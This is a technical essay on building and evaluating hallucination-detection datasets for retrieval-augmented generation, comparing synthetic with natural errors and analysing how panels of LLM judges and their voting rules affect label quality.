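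HaluEval labels a synthetic answer as hallucinated if the prompt asked for a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues object that this gives only an illusion of control over label quality, because the model may not comply and the supposedly clean examples may contain natural errors. LibreEval's 49% shows how badly such requests can fail, though HaluEval's task is easier because a short answer that differs from the right one is usually wrong. The pattern that asks for answers at the wrong level of detail is riskier, because the text may still support them. For example, "a U.S. highway" would be a useless but supported answer about Zilpo Road.

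Choosing between the two wrong answers also biases the dataset toward errors that ChatGPT judges convincing. When Li and colleagues later tested ChatGPT on the question-answering part, it classified only 62.59% of the items correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model with different weaknesses might detect the same errors more easily.

Editing a correct response leaves more of the original text in place. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of Korean conversations about finance, describes a program that finds a suitable turn in a faithful dialogue and changes a few key words. To create a contradiction, it gives priority to turns with many figures or a lot of financial jargon. Its designers worked with finance experts and drew on errors seen in deployed Korean systems. GPT-4o made all the edits for the training set, while the test set also used Gemini 2.5 Flash so that the errors would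 not all be typical of one model. People reviewed and revised every edited turn in the test set, and a model judge screened the training set. Chen and colleagues similarly advise verifying test labels and tolerating some noise in training.

The builder also knows exactly where an edit introduced the error, so span labels need no extra annotation. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* adds that a program can keep making new examples, which helps when older ones have leaked into the training data of the models under test. Arize had a similar worry about HaluEval when it started LibreEval.

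In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) checked how often such edits come out as intended. For each of 11 error types, they gave GPT-4o correct outputs, a definition of the error and three examples, and had it write five flawed versions of each output. GPT-4o then checked the results against written criteria and passed 82.3%, which left about 90,000 examples. Xu and colleagues hand-checked 1,240 of the examples GPT-4o had passed, spread across tasks and error types, and accepted only 66.37%.

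The checkers also rejected examples with the wrong error type or a badly marked span, so a failed example may still contain an error, and well under a third of the basic labels may be wrong. The sample also weighted rare and common error types equally, unlike the training data. Still, these results make it hard to trust a filter that uses the same model as the generator, especially for error types and spans. The researchers repaired failed examples where they could and ended up with 1,124 hallucinated test items. About 823 sampled items had passed unchanged, so roughly 300 of the final items needed human editing.

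### More natural errors from weaker models

The easiest way to get more natural errors without editing the responses is to use models that make more mistakes. Niu and colleagues gave the same questions and passages to six models, and *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports how often each one hallucinated. The last column of the table is calculated from those rates.

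| Model | Responses with a hallucination | Responses needed for 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.4% | 22,700 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | 12,300 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | 3,100 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2% | 2,500 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 2,500 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | 2,000 |

The drawback is that the weaker models supply nearly all the errors. In Niu and colleagues' original counts, which differ slightly from these, the two GPT models wrote a third of the answers to questions but only 7% of the hallucinated ones. A detector's score on RAGTruth's questions therefore mostly reflects how well it catches mistakes by Llama 2 and Mistral.

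Weak and strong models may also make different kinds of mistakes. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a score for how closely the sentences of a response resemble the retrieved passages. Among Llama 2 responses, hallucinated ones resembled the passages slightly less than clean ones did. Llama-2-13B, for example, mentioned a SIM card that was not in any passage. GPT-4's hallucinated responses resembled the passages more than its clean ones did. When someone asked how to clean under laptop keys without removing them, GPT-4 added an unsupported step in wording close to that of the passages. A detector that looks for words missing from the passages might catch the SIM card but would miss the extra step.

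The evidence for this difference is weak. The comparison used only RAGTruth's test split, which has 146 GPT-4 responses. At a rate of 4.4%, only about six would be hallucinated. The gaps were small, and Mistral-7B behaved like the GPT models even though it is a less capable model with a high error rate. But it is plausible that better models make subtler mistakes, and every model in the table is now several generations old. A builder whose detector will check a current model should include that model's own errors, even if finding them takes far more responses.

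### Harder questions

Changing the questions can raise the yield of errors as much as changing the model. Chen and colleagues drew the material for TRIVIA+ from five existing datasets. Error rates ranged from 14.4% for questions about COVID research to 50% for DROP, a dataset of questions that require reasoning over a paragraph. DROP supplied about 60% of the hallucinated responses in TRIVIA+. A benchmark with several domains can therefore still test mostly one kind of mistake, and this will not be visible in a single overall score.

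Another option is to leave the answer out of the context. *RAGognizer* (2026) introduces a dataset in which 2,308 of 4,623 questions have no answer in the context. The questions concern recent facts from Wikipedia, which models are less likely to know from training. Several models responded to each question, giving 18,492 responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the hallucinated tokens. The errors are natural because the models were not asked to make them, but the design favours one kind of error, answering when the model should have declined. This error matters in practice because real searches sometimes fail to find the answer, though how often depends on the system, and few systems will come near the dataset's rate of about 50%.

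### Filtering for likely errors

A filter checks finished responses for signs of error and sends only the suspicious cases to annotators. Chen and colleagues had their strongest model answer questions from the five datasets, and compared each answer with the dataset's reference answer using ROUGE, which measures word overlap. They kept the questions that scored below 0.1, then had two weaker models answer them from the same contexts. About 35% of the final responses contained a hallucination. The strongest model's rate was 18.4%, even though the filter had selected questions on which that model's answers had looked wrong.

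ROUGE is a crude sign of error because a correct answer in different words also scores low, which must account for some of the 65% of responses that turned out clean. Chen and colleagues themselves raise a more serious bias. An answer that repeats the reference almost word for word but changes one figure scores high, so the filter removes it. They reply that detectors did about equally well on responses with almost no overlap and on those nearer the cutoff. The difference was at most about 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But both groups are below the cutoff, so the comparison doesn't test detectors on the subtle errors that the filter removes.

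Prompts can also be selected by how much a model's answers to them vary. For a separate part of HaluEval, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 52,000 general instructions three times each and kept the 5,000 whose answers were least alike. These had no retrieved context, so human labellers checked the answers using search engines and their own reading. They found hallucinations in 977, or 19.5%. Selecting prompts this way misses any error that a model repeats every time, and it lets in open-ended requests where good answers naturally differ.

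People also tend to leave out the filter when they quote the result. Arize, for example, cites HaluEval as showing that nearly 20% of model responses contain hallucinations, but that rate applies only to the tenth of the instructions on which ChatGPT was least consistent.

To build FaithBench, Bao and colleagues ran five hallucination detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on summaries that ten models had written of each passage. They kept passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, because they thought it wasteful to have experts label errors that software already catches. This left 115 passages, or 66 after they removed those with noisy or contradictory text. Some passages in the source collection were easy to misread. One described a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and then a James Taylor album of the same name, and GPT-4o wrongly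 placed the song on the album.

Selecting examples on which detectors disagree removes the errors that every detector catches, as intended. It also tends to remove the errors that every detector misses, which are arguably the most dangerous because no available tool would flag them for a user. Bao and colleagues caution that their rankings of models and detectors hold only for hard cases.

The selection also lowers the scores of the five detectors that took part in it. When they split three to two on a summary, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on it is 60% or 40%. The balanced accuracies that Bao and colleagues report on FaithBench are near 50%, partly because of how they chose the passages. The selection can't fully explain the low scores, because GPT-4 Turbo and three MiniCheck detectors had no role in it and still scored below 58%.

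These filters don't change the responses, so the errors stay natural, but the sample is no longer representative. A builder can reduce this problem by recording which model, prompt and filter produced each response, and by also labelling a random sample of unfiltered responses. At LibreEval's rate of 9%, a random sample of a thousand responses would contain about 90 errors, enough to estimate the natural error rate to within about two percentage points.

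## Whether synthetic errors can stand in for natural ones

About 89% of the hallucinations in LibreEval's English data are synthetic. If those are easier to detect than natural errors, a detector's score on the dataset will overstate how well it works on real responses. A detector trained on the dataset may also learn to rely on patterns that don't help it find natural errors.

Researchers in machine translation disagreed about this too. As *Fact over Fiction* (2026) recounts, Zhou and colleagues trained a detector in 2021 on sentences that a program had corrupted and rewritten, because labelled natural errors were scarce. Two years later, Guerreiro and colleagues argued that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from those translation systems make, such as output detached from the source sentence. *UHGEval* (2023), a benchmark for Chinese language models, similarly criticizes HaluEval and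 other datasets, and instead collects errors that models made while writing freely.

### One detector on three datasets

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model as a detector separately on each dataset's training split, then tested it on the same dataset's test split. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's synthetic errors, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, which both contain natural errors. They conclude that synthetic errors look much like natural ones to people but are easier to detect, so benchmarks built from them are deceptive.

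Chen and colleagues support this with a plot. A language model first turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text. An algorithm called UMAP then compresses the embeddings to two dimensions, so that similar examples land near each other. HaluEval's hallucinated answers form a group away from the clean ones, while in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ the two mix. The plot uses a supervised version of UMAP, which uses the training labels to try to separate the two groups. The plotted points are test examples, so the separation is real. But the plot is in effect another classifier trained on the same labels, and it doesn't show which features distinguish HaluEval's hallucinated answers from its clean ones.

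The datasets also differ in much more than where their errors came from:

| | HaluEval (questions) | RAGTruth (questions) | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Synthetic | Natural | Natural |
| Task | Questions that combine several facts | Web searches | Web searches, paragraph reasoning, medical documents, Wikipedia |
| Average context, in characters | 344 | 1,300 | 9,300 |
| Models that wrote responses | 1 | 6 | 3 |
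| Share hallucinated | 50% | 29% (about 18% in the test part, judging by the published scores) | 35% |
| Fine-tuned detector, F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Fine-tuned detector, ROC-AUC | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| Prompted judge, F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Prompted judge, ROC-AUC | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random hallucinated response a higher score than a random clean one. It needs no threshold and, unlike F1, doesn't depend on how common errors are. For a judge that only answers yes or no, it equals balanced accuracy.

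The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has a much lower F1 on RAGTruth than on HaluEval, but a slightly higher ROC-AUC. Its F1 is lower only because errors are rarer in RAGTruth. With the same sensitivity and specificity it had on HaluEval, the judge would have had an F1 of about 0.59 at RAGTruth's error rate, which is below the 0.617 it got. Chen and colleagues also tried two other versions of the prompt, and the average ROC-AUC of all three is 0.82 on both datasets. So RAGTruth's natural errors are no harder for a prompted judge to detect than HaluEval's synthetic ones, although TRIVIA+ is harder.

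The fine-tuned detector's ROC-AUC falls too, so the share of errors can't explain its gap. Context length explains some of it. On TRIVIA+, the detector's F1 was 0.504 for contexts over 5,000 characters and 0.725 for those under 1,000, which is still far below 0.996. Mistakes in the human labels probably explain some more. A single TRIVIA+ annotator was right only about 77% of the time after training. Voting improves on that, but any remaining mistakes limit the score a perfect detector could get.

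Training helps much more on HaluEval than on RAGTruth or TRIVIA+. The fine-tuned detector's ROC-AUC is 0.184 higher than the judge's on HaluEval, 0.046 higher on RAGTruth and 0.011 higher on TRIVIA+. Graded scores have some advantage over yes-or-no answers on this measure, but that applies to all three datasets. The small detector apparently learned something from HaluEval's training examples that the much stronger judge wasn't using.

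### Shortcuts in HaluEval

Length alone can distinguish most of HaluEval's synthetic wrong answers from its clean ones. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that the dataset's hallucinated answers to questions average 66 characters and its clean ones 14. Of the clean answers, 90% are under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the hallucinated ones. A rule that flagged every answer of 25 characters or more would have an F1 of about 0.93, higher than every detector Chen and colleagues tested on HaluEval except the fine-tuned one. Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to make wrong answers no more than about five words longer than the right one, but a 14-character answer is only two or three words long, so five more words can triple its length.

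Style can also reveal which answers are wrong. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) points out that people wrote HaluEval's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. A simple classifier using only which words each answer contained reached an AUC of 0.966. For these reasons, the paper leaves HaluEval out of its experiments and keeps two datasets in which each wrong answer is a minimal edit of the right one, so length doesn't reveal which is wrong.

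None of this proves that the Mistral detector used length or style. Retraining it on the answers alone, without the contexts, would show how much those cues could help. But the score of 0.996 is suspicious in itself, because ChatGPT probably failed at least occasionally to produce the requested error, and a detector that checked answers against contexts would contradict the label in those cases.

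Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, got nearly the opposite result from the same dataset. Sinha tested detectors that measure how closely a response matches the context in meaning, and set them to catch about 95% of errors. When the errors were answers swapped in from other questions, the detectors raised no false alarms, but they wrongly flagged 88% of clean responses on RAGTruth and 100% on HaluEval. Sinha counts HaluEval's errors as "real" because ChatGPT wrote them, and warns that success on constructed errors may not predict success in practice.

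HaluEval is therefore the easy synthetic dataset in one paper and the hard natural one in another. The results are compatible because these similarity scores could not learn from the labels that wrong answers are longer. But they make it hard to generalize about synthetic errors. These include both swapped answers and carefully written near misses, and a near miss can be hard for one detector but trivial for another trained on the dataset's quirks. Chen and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that HaluEval is a poor test of trained detectors, but weak evidence about synthetic errors in other datasets.

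### LibreEval's recall gap

LibreEval allows a closer comparison because its natural and synthetic errors come from the same websites and models. Arize reports that several general models it had not fine-tuned had on average 22.20% lower recall on natural errors than on synthetic ones. Recall doesn't depend on the share of errors in the data, so comparing recall avoids the main problem with comparing F1 scores.

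Arize has also published conflicting statements. Its web page for the dataset, *A New Standard for Evaluating Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, gives the gap as about 35%, but also lists as a key finding that synthetic errors are "far more challenging" to detect than natural ones, the opposite of what the gap indicates. This looks like a mix-up. Elsewhere on the page, Arize treats the higher rate of hallucination in synthetic data as a sign of its difficulty, but how often models hallucinate on request has little to do with how hard those hallucinations are to detect. Both recall figures indicate that natural errors are harder to detect.

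The size of the gap is less clear. Arize gives both figures as plain percentages, which could be relative or in percentage points. If recall on synthetic errors were 80%, recall on natural errors would be 58% with a gap of 22.20 points, or 62% with a relative gap of 22.20%. The two figures could describe the same result, since a fall from 63% to 41% is 22 points, or 35% in relative terms. Or the web page may describe an earlier version of the data, since it lists 72,155 samples rather than 74,917.

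Even a 22-point gap might not mean that natural errors are harder to detect. The reference labels come from the panel, and if it wrongly flagged 3% of clean responses, about 30% of its flags on natural responses would be false alarms, compared with 3% on synthetic ones. A detector that caught 90% of true errors and passed every clean response the panel had wrongly flagged would have a measured recall of 63% on natural errors and 87% on synthetic ones, a 24-point gap even though both kinds were equally hard to detect. Real detectors repeat some of the panel's mistakes, so the effect is probably smaller, but it could account for much of the gap Arize found.

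The mix of error types also matters. Incompleteness makes up nearly half of LibreEval's natural errors but only about a fifth of its synthetic ones, and Arize's detectors did worst on it. If a detector caught 40% of incomplete responses and 80% of all other errors, its recall would be about 60% on the natural errors and 72% on the synthetic ones. This difference would disappear for a builder who doesn't count omissions as hallucinations.

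Natural errors are probably still somewhat harder for these models, but LibreEval can't show by how much. Rechecking the flagged natural errors by hand would help more than any further analysis of the existing labels.

### Training on synthetic errors

An unrealistic training set can still be useful if what the detector learns from it carries over to natural errors. Synthetic data also makes it easier to balance hallucinated and clean examples. Arize argues that natural errors alone would cover too few types to train a well-rounded detector. That claim is plausible but hard to test, because the test would need natural examples of the rarer types.

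The best evidence that synthetic training can work comes from MiniCheck, a family of small detectors. According to Tamber and colleagues, its developers had GPT-4 write hallucinated examples because human-labelled ones were scarce. Tamber and colleagues compared a seven-billion-parameter version with GPT-4o on four sets of model-written summaries, where the errors are natural and people assigned the labels:

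| Balanced accuracy | MiniCheck (7B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | 79.9% | 81.6% |
| RAGTruth (summaries) | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| TofuEval (meetings) | 78.8% | 76.3% |
| FaithBench | 55.7% | 65.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 76.6% |

MiniCheck is close to GPT-4o on three of the four benchmarks, and its average macro F1 is about one point lower (70.8% against 71.9%). It falls well behind on FaithBench, whose builders chose passages on which existing detectors disagreed. Training on synthetic errors may not prepare a detector for such cases, or a seven-billion-parameter model may be too small for them. It is also unclear how much of MiniCheck's performance comes from the synthetic errors. Tamber and colleagues describe how MiniCheck's developers created the errors it was trained on, but they don't say whether the 7B version, which came from a different company, used the same method. The earlier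 version, with 355 million parameters, averaged only 62.5%, but it still beat AlignScore (58.3%), a detector of the same size trained on other text-comparison tasks.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the transfer more directly, in scientific peer review. They had a model insert errors into human-written reviews of conference papers, and fine-tuned detectors only on these. Two experts then checked 1,161 real reviews against the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 with genuine errors.

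| | Errors caught, of 20 | Clean reviews flagged, of 1,141 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 19 | 337 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 20 | 252 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 14 | 388 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 16 | 264 |

Both detectors improved on recall and false alarms, so training did more than change how readily they flag reviews. The recall gains are negligible, at one review for one detector and two for the other. The drop in false alarms is more convincing because it rests on far more cases. These errors were natural in that nobody planted them, but human reviewers made them, and a model's errors may look different.

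False alarms also showed the weakest transfer. Lin and colleagues' published scores imply that the larger detector flagged about 4% of clean reviews in the synthetic test set. On the real reviews it flagged 22%, and only 20 of its 272 flags were right. This may be partly because the clean synthetic reviews, unlike the real ones, had been filtered for agreement with the conference's own summary of the reviews. Claude Opus 4.7, with only a prompt, caught 17 of the 20 errors with three false alarms. A detector threshold set on synthetic data is therefore likely to be wrong in use.

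Detectors trained on synthetic data are still common. *FaithLens* (2025), for example, describes a detector trained on examples that a large reasoning model generated and an automatic filter screened, with no human labelling.

### An experiment that would isolate the difference

None of these studies changes only the origin of the errors. An experiment that did would go roughly like this:

1. Have one model answer a set of questions from their contexts in the ordinary way. People label the responses, which gives natural errors and clean responses.
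2. Ask the same model for errors on the same questions and contexts. People label these too, and discard any response without an error.
3. Pair each natural error with a synthetic one of the same type and similar length.
4. Make two test sets that share the same clean responses. Add the natural errors to one and the same number of synthetic errors to the other.
5. Make two training sets in the same way from other contexts. Train the same detector on each, and run both versions on both test sets.

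Both test sets use the same clean responses, so a detector will have the same specificity on each. The share of errors is also equal by design, so any difference in a detector's scores must come from recall. Running a prompted judge on both sets would show whether synthetic errors are easier to detect. Testing the trained detectors would show whether training on synthetic errors teaches a detector to find natural ones.

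Length needs to be matched separately because answers that share a context can still differ in length. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings, each with a hallucinated and a clean answer to the same question from the same context. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the clean ones 35.0. Some of this difference may be a real property of errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that when two small models answered questions from memory, answer length predicted their natural errors about as well as some sophisticated detectors did. Matching on length therefore removes a clue that detectors could legitimately use, so it would be worth also reporting results without the matching.

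Matching on length won't remove every difference in style, so the experiment also needs a crude classifier that sees only the response. If it can tell hallucinated responses from clean ones much better than chance, a trained detector can do the same. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) has a good example of this check, in a study of whether models' written reasoning is genuine. It compares reasoning a model wrote to solve a maths problem with reasoning the same model wrote to justify an answer it already had. Both end in the same correct answer, and the detector doesn't see the instruction that produced the reasoning. Classifiers using only surface features stayed near chance for five of the seven models but reached 0.64 and 0.67 for the other two, despite the matching.

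The amount of labelling needed is manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% recall, the test sets need about 290 natural errors and 290 synthetic ones. At LibreEval's natural error rate of 9%, finding 290 natural errors means labelling about 3,200 ordinary responses. Detecting a five-point difference would take nearly four times as many.

An experiment that matches synthetic and natural errors by type would show whether a synthetic wrong date is as hard to catch as a natural one, but not whether a dataset contains wrong dates in realistic proportions. LibreEval's mix of error types is far from natural, and that would remain a problem even if the experiment found no difference in difficulty.

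### Choosing errors for training and for testing

Synthetic errors seem fine for training, and they may be the only affordable way to cover rare types. The builder should take the clean and the hallucinated responses from the same model, keep their lengths similar, and run the response-only classifier before training anything. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing every detector with such naive classifiers, and tuning it on one dataset and testing it on another. The builder should set the threshold using a few hundred natural responses with human labels, given what happened to the false alarm rate on real peer reviews.

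A test set should consist of natural errors with human labels, preferably from the models that the detector will check. About 200 natural errors are enough to measure a recall of 70% to within six or seven points. Synthetic errors can still be useful for testing rare error types separately, but scores on them shouldn't be averaged with those on natural errors. If a detector had 80% recall on LibreEval's synthetic English errors and 58% on the natural ones, its combined recall would be 77.5%, which would hide the low recall on natural errors.

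Synthetic test sets can misrank detectors as well as inflate their scores. In Chen and colleagues' results, the plain judge had the lowest F1 of six detectors on HaluEval and the highest on TRIVIA+. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) found a similar problem with synthetic questions in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*. The synthetic questions ranked search settings much as human questions did, but often put a different language model first. The systems also scored higher on the synthetic questions. A model wrote all of LibreEval's questions, so even its natural errors may be a poor guide to the errors that real users' questions would produce.

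Natural test sets will become harder to build as models improve. *OptArgus* (2026), which describes a system that checks mathematical models written by AI, left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of its natural test set because its 484 problems were too easy for them to produce enough errors. One way around this is to use what *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) calls semi-natural data, where the model tries to answer correctly but the builder withholds needed context or picks questions likely to cause errors. The sample is skewed, but it is probably a better test of a detector that will check a very strong model than deliberately written errors are.

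## Labelling with a panel of judges and combining their votes

Three models labelled every response in LibreEval: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller open model from Alibaba. Each judge received the same prompt, marked the response "hallucinated" or "factual", and wrote an explanation. The label that at least two judges chose became the reference label. Arize published all three votes and explanations with each record, so anyone who prefers another voting rule can apply it without running the judges again.

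The same panel also voted on the type of each error. With six types to choose from, the three judges can each pick a different one and leave no majority, which can't happen on a yes-or-no question. Arize calls this part of the labelling ambiguous.

### Where the judges agreed

How often all three judges gave the same label depended heavily on the question:

| Question type | Unanimous, natural responses | Unanimous, synthetic responses |
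|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.6% | 89.4% |
| Asks for images, sound or video | 61.2% | 62.4% |
| Advanced logical reasoning | 60.6% | 43.9% |

The low figure for images and sound may come from refusals, which judges could reasonably label either way without a rule. Reasoning questions are hard because the judge has to redo the reasoning to know whether the context supports the answer.

These rates give a rough idea of how reliable the labels are. Suppose each judge is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They are unanimous when all three are right or all three are wrong, which has probability

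a³ + (1 − a)³ = 1 − 3a(1 − a)

On these assumptions, the 90.6% unanimity rate on natural default questions implies that each judge is right about 97% of the time and a majority of the three about 99.7%, so about one label in 300 is wrong. The 43.9% rate on synthetic reasoning questions implies 75% for each judge and 84% for the majority, so about one label in six is wrong. The true error rates are probably higher, because judges that share a mistake are also unanimous.

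Qwen disagreed with the other two judges most often, probably because it is weaker. When Tamber and colleagues gave several models the same prompt for checking whole summaries, Qwen-2.5-7B had an average balanced accuracy of 65.7% across four benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o.

Qwen, the weakest judge on the panel, is often outvoted. This does no harm, because GPT-4o and Claude settle the label whenever they agree. But when these two strongest judges disagree, Qwen's vote decides the label.

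### How many judges, and which ones

A panel can help even when its members are unequal. Tamber and colleagues ran FaithJudge, their prompt with human-annotated examples, on several models:

| Judge or panel | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| Majority of these three | 80.7% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 84.0% |
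| Majority of all four, with ties counted as hallucinated | 80.2% |

The panel of three beat its best member by about one point but lost to a single stronger model by three points. Adding that stronger model to the panel didn't help either, since the other three could still outvote it. On other data, with a different panel, Tamber and colleagues found that voting sometimes, but not always, beat every member. So a builder choosing between one excellent judge and three decent ones should test both on a few hundred human labels before assuming that three are better.

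The other reason to mix model families is that a judge may favour its own outputs. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by how well their long responses stick to a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Its judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. In LibreEval, GPT-4o and Claude wrote many of the responses that they later judged. Majority voting reduces the effect of this bias, because a response still needs a second judge's vote to be labelled as free of hallucinations.

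Some tasks don't need a mixed panel. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes *FACTS Parametric*, a test of short factual answers judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, sampled three times per answer. A mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 ranked the models in the same order. This result is weak evidence for using a single judge on RAG responses, because the judge in *FACTS Parametric* only compares a short answer with a known correct one. Judging a RAG response requires searching a document for support, which is harder and leaves more room for judges to differ.

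### The prompt can matter more than the model

Before choosing their prompts, Jacovi and colleagues tested seven templates with each judge on 402 responses that people had labelled. The table gives the results for four templates. The first number in each cell is the share of hallucinated responses that the judge missed, and the second is the share of clean responses it flagged.

| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
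|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 73% / 7% | 95% / 4% | 94% / 1% |
| "Implicit span-level" | 45% / 11% | 87% / 1% | 87% / 3% |
| Sentence by sentence, with quoted evidence | 34% / 35% | 56% / 5% | 32% / 17% |
| The same, with a double-check | 26% / 49% | 37% / 21% | 18% / 39% |

GPT-4o caught 6% of the hallucinations with one prompt and 82% of the same ones with another. Switching between the models in the table makes far less difference. The published rates imply that only 62 of the responses were hallucinated, so each figure is uncertain by several points, but that is too little to explain the gap.

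Jacovi and colleagues selected prompts by macro F1, which counts the hallucinated and clean classes equally. Selecting by accuracy would have led to the wrong prompt. GPT-4o was right on 84.7% of responses when it gave one verdict for the whole response and 80.5% when it went sentence by sentence. The single-verdict prompt scored higher because it passed nearly everything and most responses were clean.

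They also let each judge have its own prompt. Claude did best by that measure with the implicit span-level prompt, but the other two judges missed 87% of hallucinations with it. With LibreEval's shared prompt, every judge applies the same definition, but a format that suits one judge may work very badly for another. A builder can keep the definition fixed and tune the format for each judge.

Newer models are sensitive to prompts too. *The FACTS Leaderboard* replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and tested a slightly modified prompt on 320 human-rated responses. The published scores imply that the new prompt cut GPT-5's miss rate from 72% to 32% but raised its false alarm rate from 7% to 27%. The new pair had the highest macro F1, but it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt by less than half a point, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 320 responses.

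It is less clear whether judges should reason before answering. GPT-4o missed 94% of hallucinations even when the prompt told it to think step by step before giving one verdict on the whole response. Making the judge label every sentence and quote its evidence helped far more, probably because it can't then skip the sentence with the error. Models trained to reason at length aren't always better judges either. In the tests by Tamber and colleagues, o3-mini beat GPT-4o on FaithBench but averaged slightly lower across all four benchmarks. If a judge has to write an explanation anyway, as in LibreEval, asking for it before the label takes no extra work and means the explanation can influence the answer.

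At the other extreme, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, used GPT-4o as their only judge and told it to answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" with no explanation. Across five wordings of the prompt, accuracy against human labels ranged from 74% to 86% on one dataset of questions and from 83% to 87% on another. The twelve-point range on the first dataset is large for a change of wording, though they took the results as a sign that the exact wording doesn't matter much.

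### What the judges see

A judge's prompt should include the question, the context and the response. It should leave out which model wrote the response and whether that model was asked to include an error, because a judge is more likely to report an error when its prompt suggests there is one. It should also leave out the other judges' votes, because if judges copy each other, three votes provide little more information than one.

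Annotated examples are the most useful thing to add. With the sentence-by-sentence prompt from FACTS Grounding, o3-mini had a balanced accuracy of 68.8% on FaithBench. With FaithJudge, which adds annotated summaries of the same article, it reached 84.0%. That is a gain of about 15 points, compared with one point from voting. But FaithJudge takes a lot of work, because people first have to annotate several responses to every context. LibreEval has far too many contexts for that, though a builder could do it for a small test set.

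### One judge proposes and three verify

Judges can do different jobs. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) describes a system for marking hallucinated spans in several languages. One model marks the suspicious spans in an answer. Three others each estimate the probability that each span is hallucinated, and the system keeps a span if the mean is at least 0.7. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-2.5-Max, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took turns marking the spans. The system ranked first in Arabic and Basque.

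The researchers used validation data to choose a threshold of 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 produced too many false alarms, and 0.8 missed subtle errors that people had marked. Averaging probabilities can also let one verifier's low score remove a span that a majority vote would keep. If the verifiers give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the mean is 0.67 and the system drops the span, although two of the three are nearly certain. Scores of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 average exactly 0.70, so the system keeps the span.

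The choice of proposer is important because the verifiers can only remove spans, so they can't recover an error that the proposer missed. In Italian, the overlap with human spans was 0.484 when Qwen proposed and 0.736 when GPT-4o did (1 would be a perfect match). Hikal and colleagues credit the verification step for much of their success, but all of their published runs include it, so the results don't show how much it added. A builder who wants to miss fewer errors could have two models propose spans and pool those spans before verification.

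### What each voting rule does to the labels

The voting rule determines which mistakes end up in the dataset. For example, three judges might each have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, make mistakes independently, and label 1,000 responses. If 90 of those responses are hallucinated, the rate matches the 9% in LibreEval's natural English responses.

Write s for sensitivity, f for the false alarm rate (1 − specificity, here 0.05) and p for the share of responses that are hallucinated. The panel's own sensitivity S and false alarm rate F depend on the rule:

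- **Majority:** S = s³ + 3s²(1 − s) and F = f³ + 3f²(1 − f)
- **Unanimity**, where all three must flag the response: S = s³ and F = f³
- **Any single flag:** S = 1 − (1 − s)³ and F = 1 − (1 − f)³

The share of true errors that the panel misses is 1 − S. The share of its "hallucinated" labels that are wrong is

(1 − p)F / (pS + (1 − p)F)

For the majority rule, S is 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939, and F is 0.000125 + 0.007125 = 0.00725. The panel catches 84.5 of the 90 hallucinations and wrongly flags 6.6 of the 910 clean responses, so 6.6 / 91.1, or 7%, of its "hallucinated" labels are wrong. The other rules work out as follows:

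| Rule | Hallucinations caught, of 90 | Clean responses flagged, of 910 | "Hallucinated" labels that are wrong | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 76.5 | 45.5 | 37% | 15% |
| Majority of three | 84.5 | 6.6 | 7% | 6% |
| Unanimity | 55.3 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 39% |
| Any single flag | 89.7 | 129.8 | 59% | 0.3% |

A single judge that seems quite good is wrong about more than a third of the responses it labels "hallucinated". A majority vote produces fewer false flags and misses fewer hallucinations. Requiring a unanimous vote nearly eliminates false flags but misses more hallucinations, so it suits a builder who wants a clean collection of hallucinations to study. Accepting a flag from any one judge misses very few hallucinations but produces more false flags. This makes it a good first screen, since people would check 219 of the 1,000 responses and find nearly all 90 errors.

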